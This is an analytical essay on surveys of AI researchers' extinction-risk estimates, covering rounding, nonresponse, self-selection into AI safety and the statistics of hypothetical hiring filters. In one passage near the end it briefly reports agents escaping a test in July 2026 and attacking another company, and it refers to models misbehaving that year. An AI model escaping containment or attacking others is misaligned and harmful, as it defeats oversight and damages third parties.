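Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Commenters pointed out that the term usually means losing nearly all of it. He replied that the threshold hardly matters to someone who expects an AGI failure to destroy at least 98% of the future's value, though he might specify a percentage if he ran the survey again. The ambiguity probably matters most for people who expect milder failures, who are also the people a hiring filter would be most likely to exclude.

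The summit's wording had a similar problem. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's were around.

This kind of spread is not evidence about hiring. Two people with the same expectations about AI could give estimates 30 percentage points apart, and an interviewer who talked to both for an hour might find no reason to prefer one over the other.

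### Rounding to 5% or 10%

Few people hold an estimate as precise as 11.3%, and the figures they report tend to be round numbers. The quartiles that Hanania cites from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 are 1%, 10% and 25%, and three of Bensinger's respondents gave exactly 10% for both questions.

If people round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 50% could mean anything from 47.5% to 52.5%, a range 0.2 wide in log-odds. An answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, a range 1.15 wide. Rounding would therefore hide much more disagreement at the low end, where the optimists are. Nobody at the summit answered below 5%, but some of those who answered 5% may have had 3% or 4% in mind, so the absence of lower answers is weak evidence that the field excludes optimists.

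People may write 5% simply to mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts discusses a study in which researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in response to the ordinary question.

Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once. She argues that someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who have not, which would be surprising if further thought usually led people to tiny numbers. These replies defend a 5% median well, but they are less useful for interpreting answers of 1%, which might reflect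 real estimates of 1% or a thousandth of that.

### Who is asking and who is listening

The two surveys of 2021 may have biased answers in opposite directions, which could explain part of the gap between their medians. Bensinger warned that respondents who knew he considered the risk high might have given answers he would approve of, and that others might have been influenced by the forum argument that led to his survey. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of percentages to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought respondents would take such a list as a sign that low answers are normal. Nobody seems to have tested how large either effect was.

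A nudge that affects everyone changes the average more than the spread, so it is a bigger problem for the filter reading, which relies on the average being suspiciously high.

Some people are also uneasy about giving their true number. One respondent to a similar survey in 2020 recalled feeling odd about writing 65% where they expected reputable colleagues to write 10%. They wrote it anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. Bensinger suspected that giving a low but worrying estimate in public makes someone sound like a sober scientist, while giving a high one makes them sound like a doomsday prophet. Jacob Coxon, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, accused AI executives of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear privately.

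Narayanan and Kapoor see the opposite pressure inside the safety community, where they think a high estimate shows commitment. Both accounts may be right, since the audiences differ. Either way, staff who adjust their answers towards the local norm will seem to agree more than they do, and readers could mistakenly attribute that agreement to hiring.

People can also move towards their colleagues' views for honest reasons. Some respondents report the probability they reach from the arguments alone, while others adjust it because well-informed people disagree with them. A commenter on Bensinger's results suggested asking for both numbers and predicted the adjusted ones would be closer together. An interviewer who asks candidates to explain their reasoning is likely to hear mostly the unadjusted view, so a survey of adjusted estimates could understate the disagreement employers encounter.

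### Whether the numbers are beliefs at all

Some critics doubt that reported probabilities reflect settled beliefs. In a forum debate about machine learning researchers, one commenter argued that most of them don't normally consider extinction as a possible outcome and have no actual belief about its probability, even though they will give a number when surveyed. This is plausible for people who first see the question in a survey, but less so for safety researchers, many of whom have argued about their estimates for years. Still, many of Bensinger's respondents described their estimates as uncertain or unstable.

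Others would prefer not to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish article on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, mentions a group who thought too little was known for any estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also notes that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation.

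Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case against the numbers. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Insurers can use past cases because they have records of similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can use a theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, but AI risk depends on technology and politics that nobody can model in this way. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement. The 2026 version of their essay adds that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

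Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, even if it is good enough to earn trust in their judgement. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that they never go below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who forecast AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

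Grace defends asking for the guesses by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. But she agrees that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the estimates are useless as forecasts but may still be evidence about hiring. They write that the estimates mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI", which is close to what someone looking for a hiring filter needs to measure. They also suspect that forecasts depend heavily on the views people held when they entered the community, because there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind. If so, a researcher's answer today is a fair guide to what they thought when they were interviewed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration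 on AI risk* gives some support for a link between the estimates and broader attitudes. Its sceptical forecasters typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

Their claim about signalling is a bigger problem for the inference. If people state a high p(doom) to show that they belong, a recruit may give a higher answer within months of joining, and the survey would then measure group membership instead of the opinion the employer saw when hiring.

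### What the missing answers could hide

Survey results leave out the people who did not reply, even if every answer is honest and precise. Bensinger's survey got 44 answers from about 117 people invited. Suppose a quarter of the respondents, or 11 people, gave estimates below some level. The share of everyone invited with estimates below that level could then be anywhere from 9% (11/117), if all 73 non-respondents were above it, to 72% (84/117), if all 73 were below it.

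In general, with a response rate r and a share s among respondents, the true share lies between:

rs and rs + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits always equals the proportion of invited people who didn't answer, however large the survey. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett received 75 answers from 135 people, so a view held by a quarter of respondents could be held by anywhere from 14% to 58% of those invited. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 received 2,052 answers from 19,874 invitations, so for a quarter of its respondents the limits would be 3% and 92%. Readers can't calculate the limits for the summit without its response rate.

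The truth is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but narrowing the range requires an assumption. If the share among Bensinger's non-respondents were between half and twice the share among respondents, the overall figure would be between 17% and 41%. Some survey designs make such assumptions easier to accept. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its 2023 invitations, and it paid people to respond. It also found that respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group. Bensinger's survey, by contrast, was openly about existential risk. He checked whether his MIRI colleagues were more likely to respond, and found that they made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether optimists at other organisations ignored the survey.

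Missing answers barely weaken the argument against a hard filter, because one honest optimist is enough to make it. But they leave a lot of room to argue either for or against a soft filter.

### What unstable answers could add

Noise here means variation in a person's answers that doesn't come from a change in their views. It makes a group look more divided than it is. The effect is easiest to estimate for the 2026 summit survey, because its organisers published the middle half of the answers.

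In log-odds, 14% is −1.82 and 50% is 0, so the middle half of the answers spans 1.82 units. The middle half of a bell curve spans about 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.82 / 1.35, which is coincidentally also about 1.35. A curve with this standard deviation, centred on the 25% median (−1.10 in log-odds), has a middle half that runs from about 12% to 45%. This differs a little from the published 14–50% because the real answers are not symmetrical around the median.

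Suppose that only 60% of the variance is stable belief and the rest is noise. The 60% is illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured it for safety researchers. The standard deviation of the stable part is then 1.35 × √0.6, or 1.05, and the middle half narrows to about 14–40%, so most of the disagreement remains after the noise is removed.

Noise distorts the ends of the range more than the middle. On the fitted curve, about 9% of answers fall below 5%, but only about 4% of stable beliefs do. Someone in this group who answered 2% would most likely have a stable estimate of around 6%, because extreme answers tend to contain more noise. A single 2% answer is therefore weaker evidence against a 5% minimum for hiring than it looks, unless the respondent has explained it or given it more than once.

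The curve fits badly at both ends. It predicts that about five of the 59 attendees would answer below 5% and about four would answer 70% or more, but none answered below 5% and nine answered 70% or more. Rounding could account for some of the missing low answers. If everyone with an estimate between 2.5% and 5% wrote 5%, the curve would predict fewer than two answers below 5%.

### Asking the same people twice

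To replace the assumed 60% with a measured figure, someone would have to ask the same safety researchers the same question twice, a few weeks apart, with little news in between. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and answered objections. Eighty-nine people chose one of seven probability ranges before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Sixty-one per cent chose the same range both times. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight chose the same range and two chose a lower one.

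Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Noise should move about as many people up as down, so it would explain about 12 of the 89 pairs of answers. Most of the changes were probably due to persuasion or a wish to agree with the speaker. The estimate for noise is rough and may well be too low, because the ranges were up to 20 points wide and people could easily remember what they had chosen an hour earlier. The audience was also mostly members of the public, half of whom had started at 40–60% or higher.

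The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some indirect evidence over a longer period. Narayanan and Kapoor quote its organisers as reporting that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. If the forecasts had not reflected beliefs, they would probably have changed more over months of argument. The 272 experts in the study that IDM describes also answered in several rounds, but they saw one another's reasoning between rounds, so any changes would reflect a mix of instability and persuasion.

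### A checklist for reading a survey of risk estimates

1. Check that every estimate answers the same question, with the same outcome, deadline and conditions.
2. Read the comments, if there are any, for signs that people understood the question differently.
3. See whether the cut-off falls on a round number. Count both "under 5%" and "5% or less".
4. Find out who ran the survey, what respondents knew about that person's views, and whether colleagues or managers could see the answers.
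5. Subtract the response rate from 100%. The result is how far apart the limits on any proportion are.
6. Use the middle half of the answers to judge the spread, and convert it to log-odds before comparing it with another group's.
7. Look for repeat answers from the same people. Without them, assume that the most extreme respondents are probably somewhat less extreme than they appear.

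## Estimating how far people select themselves into the field

Safety researchers give higher risk estimates than other AI researchers, and part of that gap may exist before employers choose whom to hire. Judging how much employers add to it would require knowing how worried the applicants already were.

Measuring self-selection properly would take two surveys, one of everyone with the skills and freedom to take a job in AI safety and one of those who applied. The difference between the two groups' risk estimates would show the effect of self-selection. Comparing the applicants' estimates with those of the people hired would then show the effect of employers' choices.

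Nobody appears to have carried out either survey. There is no list of the people who could have been hired, since a safety team might take a machine learning engineer, a physicist or a philosopher. Employers do have lists of applicants, but none seems to have published the applicants' risk estimates. Honest answers would also be hard to get, because an applicant asked by an employer will wonder which answer gets the job. An outside group could ask instead, but it would need the employer to hand over the names.

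### Surveys of AI researchers as a substitute

Most comparisons therefore use surveys of people who publish on AI. Many of these people could do technical safety work, but the surveys miss most candidates for policy jobs. The latest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026 but reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio, the organisers invited people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals, and the 1,580 are those left after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

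Across the three versions of the extinction question, 1,489 people gave a mean estimate of 18.2%. About 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

The earlier figure had been stable for years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016, though it mentioned another team's finding of 2% on a similar question. AI experts forecasting in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 3%, which is lower partly because their question covered only extinction by 2100.

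Researchers outside safety may have become more worried since December 2024. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. These answers are not probabilities of extinction, and there is no earlier poll with the same question to compare them with. Still, the 2026 summit's answers came 14 months after those from December 2024, which may make the gap between them look larger than it is.

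Concerned researchers may also be more likely to respond, which would make outsiders look more worried than they are and the gap look too small. Grace of AI Impacts thinks that safety researchers probably do respond more often, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in disgust at the questions about extinction. She also knows of a few people who refused to take part because of their views, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. None of these effects looks large enough to change the median much.

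### Why only 3% named existential risk

A University College London survey seems to give a very different picture. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. Grace criticises the survey's methods. The response rate was 4%, and the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Although Grace runs a competing survey, her criticisms are specific enough to check.

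Even a perfect survey might have found a low figure, because people asked to name one worry give many different answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, let each choose three of 24 kinds of risk. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. An open question that allows only one answer will usually produce even smaller shares.

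The 3% is therefore compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, and it may be the more useful figure for thinking about who applies. People are more likely to change careers over the danger that worries them most than over another to which they give a 10% chance. The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey points the same way. After reading a short summary of the alignment problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now.

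Many AI researchers take the risk seriously when asked about it, but very few think of it unprompted. Safety employers presumably receive most of their applications from those few, whose estimates could easily be much higher than the average AI researcher's.

### AI researchers are a selected group too

AI researchers also chose their field, so their estimates are not a neutral baseline. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes an academic's recollection of a meeting, less than a decade earlier, where futurists and AI researchers discussed the long-term future. The academics were averse to speculation because earlier generations had promised too much, the field had lost its reputation during "AI winters", and researchers had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. A student who loved speculating about superintelligence in those years might have felt uncomfortable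 in an AI department, so academics' low risk estimates may partly reflect who was willing to join the field.

The choice of baseline also depends on the employer. A safety team at OpenAI recruits partly from people who already work at AI companies, and those people may think differently from professors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

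The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few company researchers, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. If these researchers are more worried about AI than academics are, the gap in risk estimates between a company's safety team and the people it could have hired is smaller than it appears in the published figures.

But some weak evidence points in the other direction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked people to rate their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. The industry group seems to have had only 14 people, and Field did not separate the leading AI companies from other firms.

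### Who has a reason to apply

Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to spend a career on it. Such views were common in Field's survey, where 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Asked what was most implausible about a passage they had read, one respondent wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." This person seems unlikely to apply to a safety team. Yet 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them apparently approve of this work without wanting to do it themselves.

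A reader of Hanania's newsletter argued that 2% and 17% chances of human extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to make the risk many times smaller. Someone who reasons like this could estimate the risk at 2% and still think AI safety is the most important job in the world. So self-selection should mostly remove people who put the risk far below 1% or who find the whole subject silly.

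The 2026 summit suggests that self-selection keeps many people with very low risk estimates out of the field. In December 2024, about a quarter of AI researchers gave an estimate of 1% or less. If the summit's 59 respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, about 15 would have done the same, but none did. Even if people at 1% or less were only a tenth as likely as everyone else to enter the field, about two respondents should have given such an estimate. This is only a rough illustration, because the organisers chose whom to invite and asked about extinction from all causes, but self-selection among people with very low estimates would need to be strong to produce this result by itself.

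People with the highest estimates also have reasons to stay away, at least from some employers. Someone who gives a 95% chance of catastrophe may see AI companies as the cause of the problem and prefer to campaign against them. They may also think technical research is too slow to matter. According to SMARTmania, Jeffrey Ladish, the one former Anthropic employee in Palisade's interviews, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Someone who reached the same conclusion earlier might never have applied.

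Self-selection can therefore reduce the number of people with very low or very high risk estimates. A company's safety team might have a high average estimate and a fairly narrow spread even if interviewers didn't consider applicants' views on risk. At an organisation such as MIRI, where applicants know that the founders are extremely worried, self-selection would more likely raise the average and remove only the lowest estimates.

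### Does reading about the risk persuade people or attract them?

Field found that people who knew safety concepts were more worried about AI risk. This could be because the safety literature is persuasive, or because people who are already worried seek it out.

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded. They rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of it, but that figure covers only those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

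People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Squaring that figure gives 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Other differences look bigger. Of those who were familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

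Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. A correlation can't establish this, but his survey also included a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages and measured their views before and after. Three were warnings about dangerous technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly increase worry more than the magazine article did.

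This is weak evidence against the idea that reading persuades people. Still, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each passage. An experiment this small would miss a modest effect. Safety researchers have also usually read and argued about the subject for much longer than five minutes. The hour-long Harvard event described earlier moved some people's estimates, mostly upwards.

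AI Impacts found the same median among people who had barely thought about the subject, which is harder to reconcile with the view that ignorance explains low estimates. But people who read the literature and found it completely convincing may have gone to work on AI safety and stopped publishing at mainstream conferences. The readers left in the survey would then mainly be those who found it less convincing, and the survey would understate the effect of reading.

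The same people are probably both drawn to the field by worry and made more worried by reading about it. A student who is slightly more worried than average picks up a book on AI risk, becomes more worried, reads more, and applies for a fellowship. Nobody has followed a group of students from before their first reading to find out how much of their final estimate was there at the start. The split makes no difference to an employer, because all of this happens before the application arrives.

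### What kind of person the literature attracts

Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asking for their reactions. According to Field, one result was that machine learning researchers preferred material that was written by other machine learning researchers and was more technical and less philosophical.

The essays by Yudkowsky that drew many prominent safety researchers into the field mostly make abstract arguments about systems that do not yet exist. If most machine learning researchers dislike that style, the people who came in through those essays are likely to be unusually comfortable with it, and they probably have higher risk estimates than colleagues who trust only experiments. Field's results are consistent with this, since his most worried participants knew more about safety theory and slightly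 less about ordinary machine learning.

This self-selection may be weakening. Much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models, and a student can enter the field through papers that look like any other machine learning paper. If style matters as much as Gates's interviews suggest, researchers who joined recently should have lower or more varied estimates than those who joined ten years ago. A survey could test this by asking when each person entered the field, although views also change with time on the job.

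### The lack of data from training fellowships

Training fellowships would be a good place to measure self-selection, because they take people near the start of their careers and receive far more applications than they can accept. A fellowship could ask applicants for their risk estimates, promise that nobody selecting applicants would see the answers, and later compare the answers of accepted and rejected applicants. No fellowship appears to have published such figures, or even its participants' estimates on arrival.

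The closest thing to an estimate of self-selection is in Field's survey. Most of its safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which Field also attended. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers differed greatly from academics, averaging 1.57 against 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 1.29 against 2.93 on the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs.

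But the group probably had only seven people, since all nine of its published averages are whole-number multiples of one seventh, to the nearest hundredth. Field did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, and he surveyed the fellows after the fellowship had selected them. The figures suggest that people at this early stage are already much more worried than academics, but they can't show whether that is because of who applied, whom the fellowship accepted, or what the fellows read after they arrived.

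### Theologians and God

In an online argument about whether AI insiders believe in doom, one participant listed alarmed researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Another replied that all of them had always worked on alignment, which creates the "theologians mostly believe in God" problem. People who already believe in God are more likely to study theology, so a survey of theologians is weak evidence about whether God exists. The commenter said better evidence would be someone who had built AI systems switching to alignment, because that would suggest that technical knowledge leads to concern.

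The comparison with theologians is a good reason not to treat safety researchers' average estimate as a neutral panel's. It is less useful for judging employers. Self-selection can explain why most theologians are believers without theology departments rejecting atheists, and the same goes for safety teams. If anything, the comparison weakens the argument that employers filter by belief, because it suggests they don't need to.

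Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two cases of the kind the commenter wanted. They became famous for mainstream AI research and later warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, puts the risk at less than 1%. With so few famous researchers, it is easy to pick examples that support either side. It would be more informative to know what share of all the researchers who learn a great deal about how AI systems work become more worried, and what share become less worried.

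The comparison also has an important limit, because most AI researchers outside safety believe there is some risk. Half of them give at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, including many with no professional interest in the subject. Self-selection may explain why safety researchers are more worried than their colleagues, but it can't be the only reason people in AI are worried.

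Knowing a subject can also be a reason to worry about it. People who study earthquakes probably think about them more than other people do, partly because they were already interested and partly because they know where the faults are. Earthquakes keep happening, so seismologists find out when they are wrong. Safety researchers get much less feedback about extinction, so it is hard to tell how much of their extra concern is knowledge. They do get some feedback about the steps that might lead to extinction. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, both sceptics and worriers could compare what happened with what they had expected.

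### Selection of arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that selection acts on arguments as well as on people. Roughly, he reasons that people who find AI risk convincing spend years looking for arguments that support it, improving them and answering objections, while people who find it unconvincing mostly work on other things. A newcomer then meets many polished arguments for worrying and a few hasty ones against, and would meet much the same arguments even if the risk were low.

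If this is right, it could raise estimates throughout the field without any selection. A typical student who read everything fairly would end up more worried than they should be.

One reply is that objections to AI risk are not especially hard to find. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the most common ones as his nine statements. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have also published long and careful criticisms. But most of the objections in the interviews came from people responding on the spot, so they are not an equal match for arguments that others have spent years refining. A longer list of objections doesn't fully answer Sempere's point, which is about effort.

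A better reply to Sempere is that some of the evidence does not come from people looking for arguments. The companies whose models misbehaved in 2026 had commercial reasons to want them to behave well. Selection can still affect which incidents get attention, but it has less effect on whether they happen. Sempere's argument is strongest for estimates that rest on theory alone. Those were probably more common in 2021, when two of the main surveys took place, than they are now.

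It is also hard to know how much to discount a risk estimate for self-selection. A reader who thinks the existing arguments are one-sided could ask what the best opponents would have written with the same time and money. Any answer would be a guess, and people who already doubt the risk will probably guess that the missing arguments are strong.

### How much of the gap self-selection could explain

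The size of the gap depends on which surveys one compares. The table pairs each survey of safety researchers with the closest available question asked of AI researchers, though the wording and dates still differ within each pair.

| Safety researchers | AI researchers | Medians | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's second question, 2021 | Catastrophe from human inability to control AI, 2022 | 30% and 10% | 40% and 21% |
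| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | Catastrophe from AI advances, 2022 | 10% and 5% | 23% and 16% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Three versions of the extinction question, December 2024 | 25% and 10% | 34% and 18% |

The median estimate at the summit was 25%, so about half of its respondents gave 25% or more. Only 26% of AI researchers gave estimates that high. If employers ignore risk estimates, nobody changes their mind after joining, and the AI researchers are the people who could have been hired, then people at 25% or above would have to be about 2.8 times as likely to enter the field as people below 25%.

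If a share *a* of the original group is above the line, and people above it are *k* times as likely to enter, their share of the field is:

ka / (ka + 1 − a)

Setting this equal to one half gives k = (1 − a)/a, which is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. So self-selection could explain the whole difference between 26% and 50% if AI researchers who put the risk at 25% or more were about 2.8 times as likely as their colleagues to go into safety. If they were twice as likely, their share of the field would be 41%, which would account for a little under two thirds of the difference. If they were one and a half times as likely, their share would be 35%, which would account for about a third.

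A ratio of 2.8 doesn't seem high, given how directly a person's risk estimate bears on whether the job is worth doing. The University College London result gives another way to estimate self-selection. Suppose that the 3% of researchers whose main worry is existential risk all put it at 25% or more, and that everyone else is equally likely to enter the field whatever their estimate. The 3% would then need to be 17 times as likely as everyone else to become safety researchers. That is a large ratio, but the field exists to address their main worry about AI.

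The other two comparisons require ratios of about 3 (Bensinger's second question) and at most about 1.4 (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett). The second ratio is so low that it would be surprising if self-selection did not account for it.

There are also many worried researchers to hire. If the respondents to the December 2024 survey were typical of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, about 5,000 of the 20,000 put the risk at 25% or more. Bensinger's survey went to about 117 people in total. Organisations with about that many staff between them could fill every post with worried researchers without rejecting any optimists, if enough of the 5,000 applied.

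The audience at the Harvard event shows how large an effect self-selection might have when no employer is involved. Before the talk began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers on a similar question in 2023. That gap of 34 percentage points is about twice the gap in means between the summit's attendees and AI researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute the Harvard gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to the wording, the answer format, the kind of people surveyed and the two years that had passed. The comparison is loose because most of the audience were not researchers. But attending took only an evening, and self-selection is probably stronger when people are choosing a career.

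Nobody has measured the ratio, which could be anywhere from slightly above one to well above three. It would be reasonable to guess that self-selection explains more than half of the gap, since a ratio of two is enough for that. If the ratio is near three, employers' choices need not have contributed to the higher average. If it is higher still, employers might be reducing the gap, for instance by preferring applicants who are hopeful about solving the problem. Surveys of existing staff can't distinguish these possibilities, because they show only the combined result of who applied and who was hired.

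## Calculating what a hiring filter would do to the spread

A cut-off and a tilt would affect staff estimates differently, and both effects can be calculated for a given starting group. The simplest starting group is AI researchers, whose median was 10% in December 2024, or −2.20 in log-odds. If their estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.35, the figure fitted to the 2026 summit, the middle half of the group runs from about 4% to 22%. Their real answers are more spread out and more lopsided, which changes some of the results a good deal, but the bell curve makes it easier to follow how each filter works.

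### A cut-off at 5%

Suppose nobody with an estimate below 5% is hired. In log-odds, 5% is −2.94, which is 0.55 standard deviations below the centre of the curve. About 29% of a bell curve lies below that point, so about 71% of the group remains.

Statisticians call what remains a truncated normal distribution. For a curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at c:

α = (c − μ) / σ

λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

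new mean = μ + σλ

new standard deviation = σ √(1 + αλ − λ²)

Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of the curve below α. With a 5% cut-off, α is −0.55 and λ is 0.342/0.710, or 0.48. The mean rises from −2.20 to −1.55, which is equivalent to a probability of 17.6%. The standard deviation falls 29%, from 1.35 to 0.96.

The narrowing disappears if one measures in percentage points. The middle half of the group spans 17 points before the cut-off and 19 points after it (from about 9% to 28%). A reader using this measure would conclude that turning away every optimist had made the staff's estimates slightly more varied.

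### Testing the cut-off on the surveys

The 2% answer in Bensinger's 2021 survey counts strongly against a universal cut-off at 5%, though not against a cut-off at one particular employer.

A hiring cut-off can also be tested against the 2026 summit, where the attendees' median answer was 25% and their lowest was 5%. A cut-off at 5% would raise the median of the assumed curve only to about 15.5%. Raising it to 25% would take a cut-off at about 13%. The researchers' actual answers give a similar result. About half of those who gave at least 10% gave at least 25%, so removing everyone below 10% would leave a group with a median of about 25%. A single cut-off therefore can't produce the attendees' median without excluding the people who answered 5%.

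The bottom of the range is more awkward for the no-filter reading. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers' account of the results, has no answer below 5%, while the fitted curve predicts about five among the 59. If each attendee independently had the 8.6% chance of answering below 5% that the curve implies, the chance of no such answers would be:

(1 − 0.086)⁵⁹ ≈ 0.005

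That chance is half a per cent, which looks like strong evidence that something had removed the optimists, but it rises to about 18% if everyone with an estimate between 2.5% and 5% rounded it up to 5%.

The curve also predicts too few answers at the top, where nobody suspects employers of a cut-off. It gives only about a 3% chance of nine or more answers of at least 70%, and the summit had nine. Its mean is too low as well, at about 30% compared with the published 34%. Since the curve fits poorly at the top for reasons unrelated to hiring, it could easily fit poorly at the bottom for such reasons too.

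### A tilt towards higher estimates

Now suppose that employers reject nobody outright, but a person's chance of being hired is proportional to exp(bx), where x is their estimate in log-odds and b is how strongly the estimate affects that chance. Estimates make no difference when b is zero, and each additional unit of log-odds doubles the chance when b is 0.69.

The bell curve for the starting group has a height proportional to:

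exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² )

To find the curve for the people who get through, multiply this by exp(bx) and complete the square in the exponent:

−(x − μ)² / 2σ² + bx = −(x − μ − bσ²)² / 2σ² + a constant

The constant does not depend on x, so it changes how many people get through but not how common each estimate is among them. The remaining factor is a bell curve with the same σ, centred at μ + bσ². A tilt therefore moves the whole group up without changing its spread in log-odds.

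To move the median from 10% to 25%, the centre has to rise by 1.10, from −2.20 to −1.10. The variance σ² is 1.35², or 1.82, so b is 1.10/1.82, or about 0.60. That is slightly less than a doubling for each unit.

A person whose estimate is 30% is 2.63 units above a person whose estimate is 3%. With b at 0.60, the first person is exp(0.60 × 2.63), or about five, times as likely to end up in the group. That is a large advantage by the standards of ordinary recruitment, and if an employer gave it to applicants on purpose, few people would call the process open to optimists.

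Yet the tilt is almost impossible to detect from the spread. In the starting group, 29% of people give estimates below 5%, compared with about 9% of those who get through the filter. The filtered group therefore has less than a third of the optimists expected from a random draw, but its standard deviation is still 1.35 and it still includes people at 2%. In percentage points, the staff look far more varied than the starting group, because the middle half of their estimates runs from 12% to 45% instead of from 4% to 22%.

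The main weakness in the argument that a wide spread proves there is no filter is that strong screening would also leave a wide spread, provided the screening was gradual.

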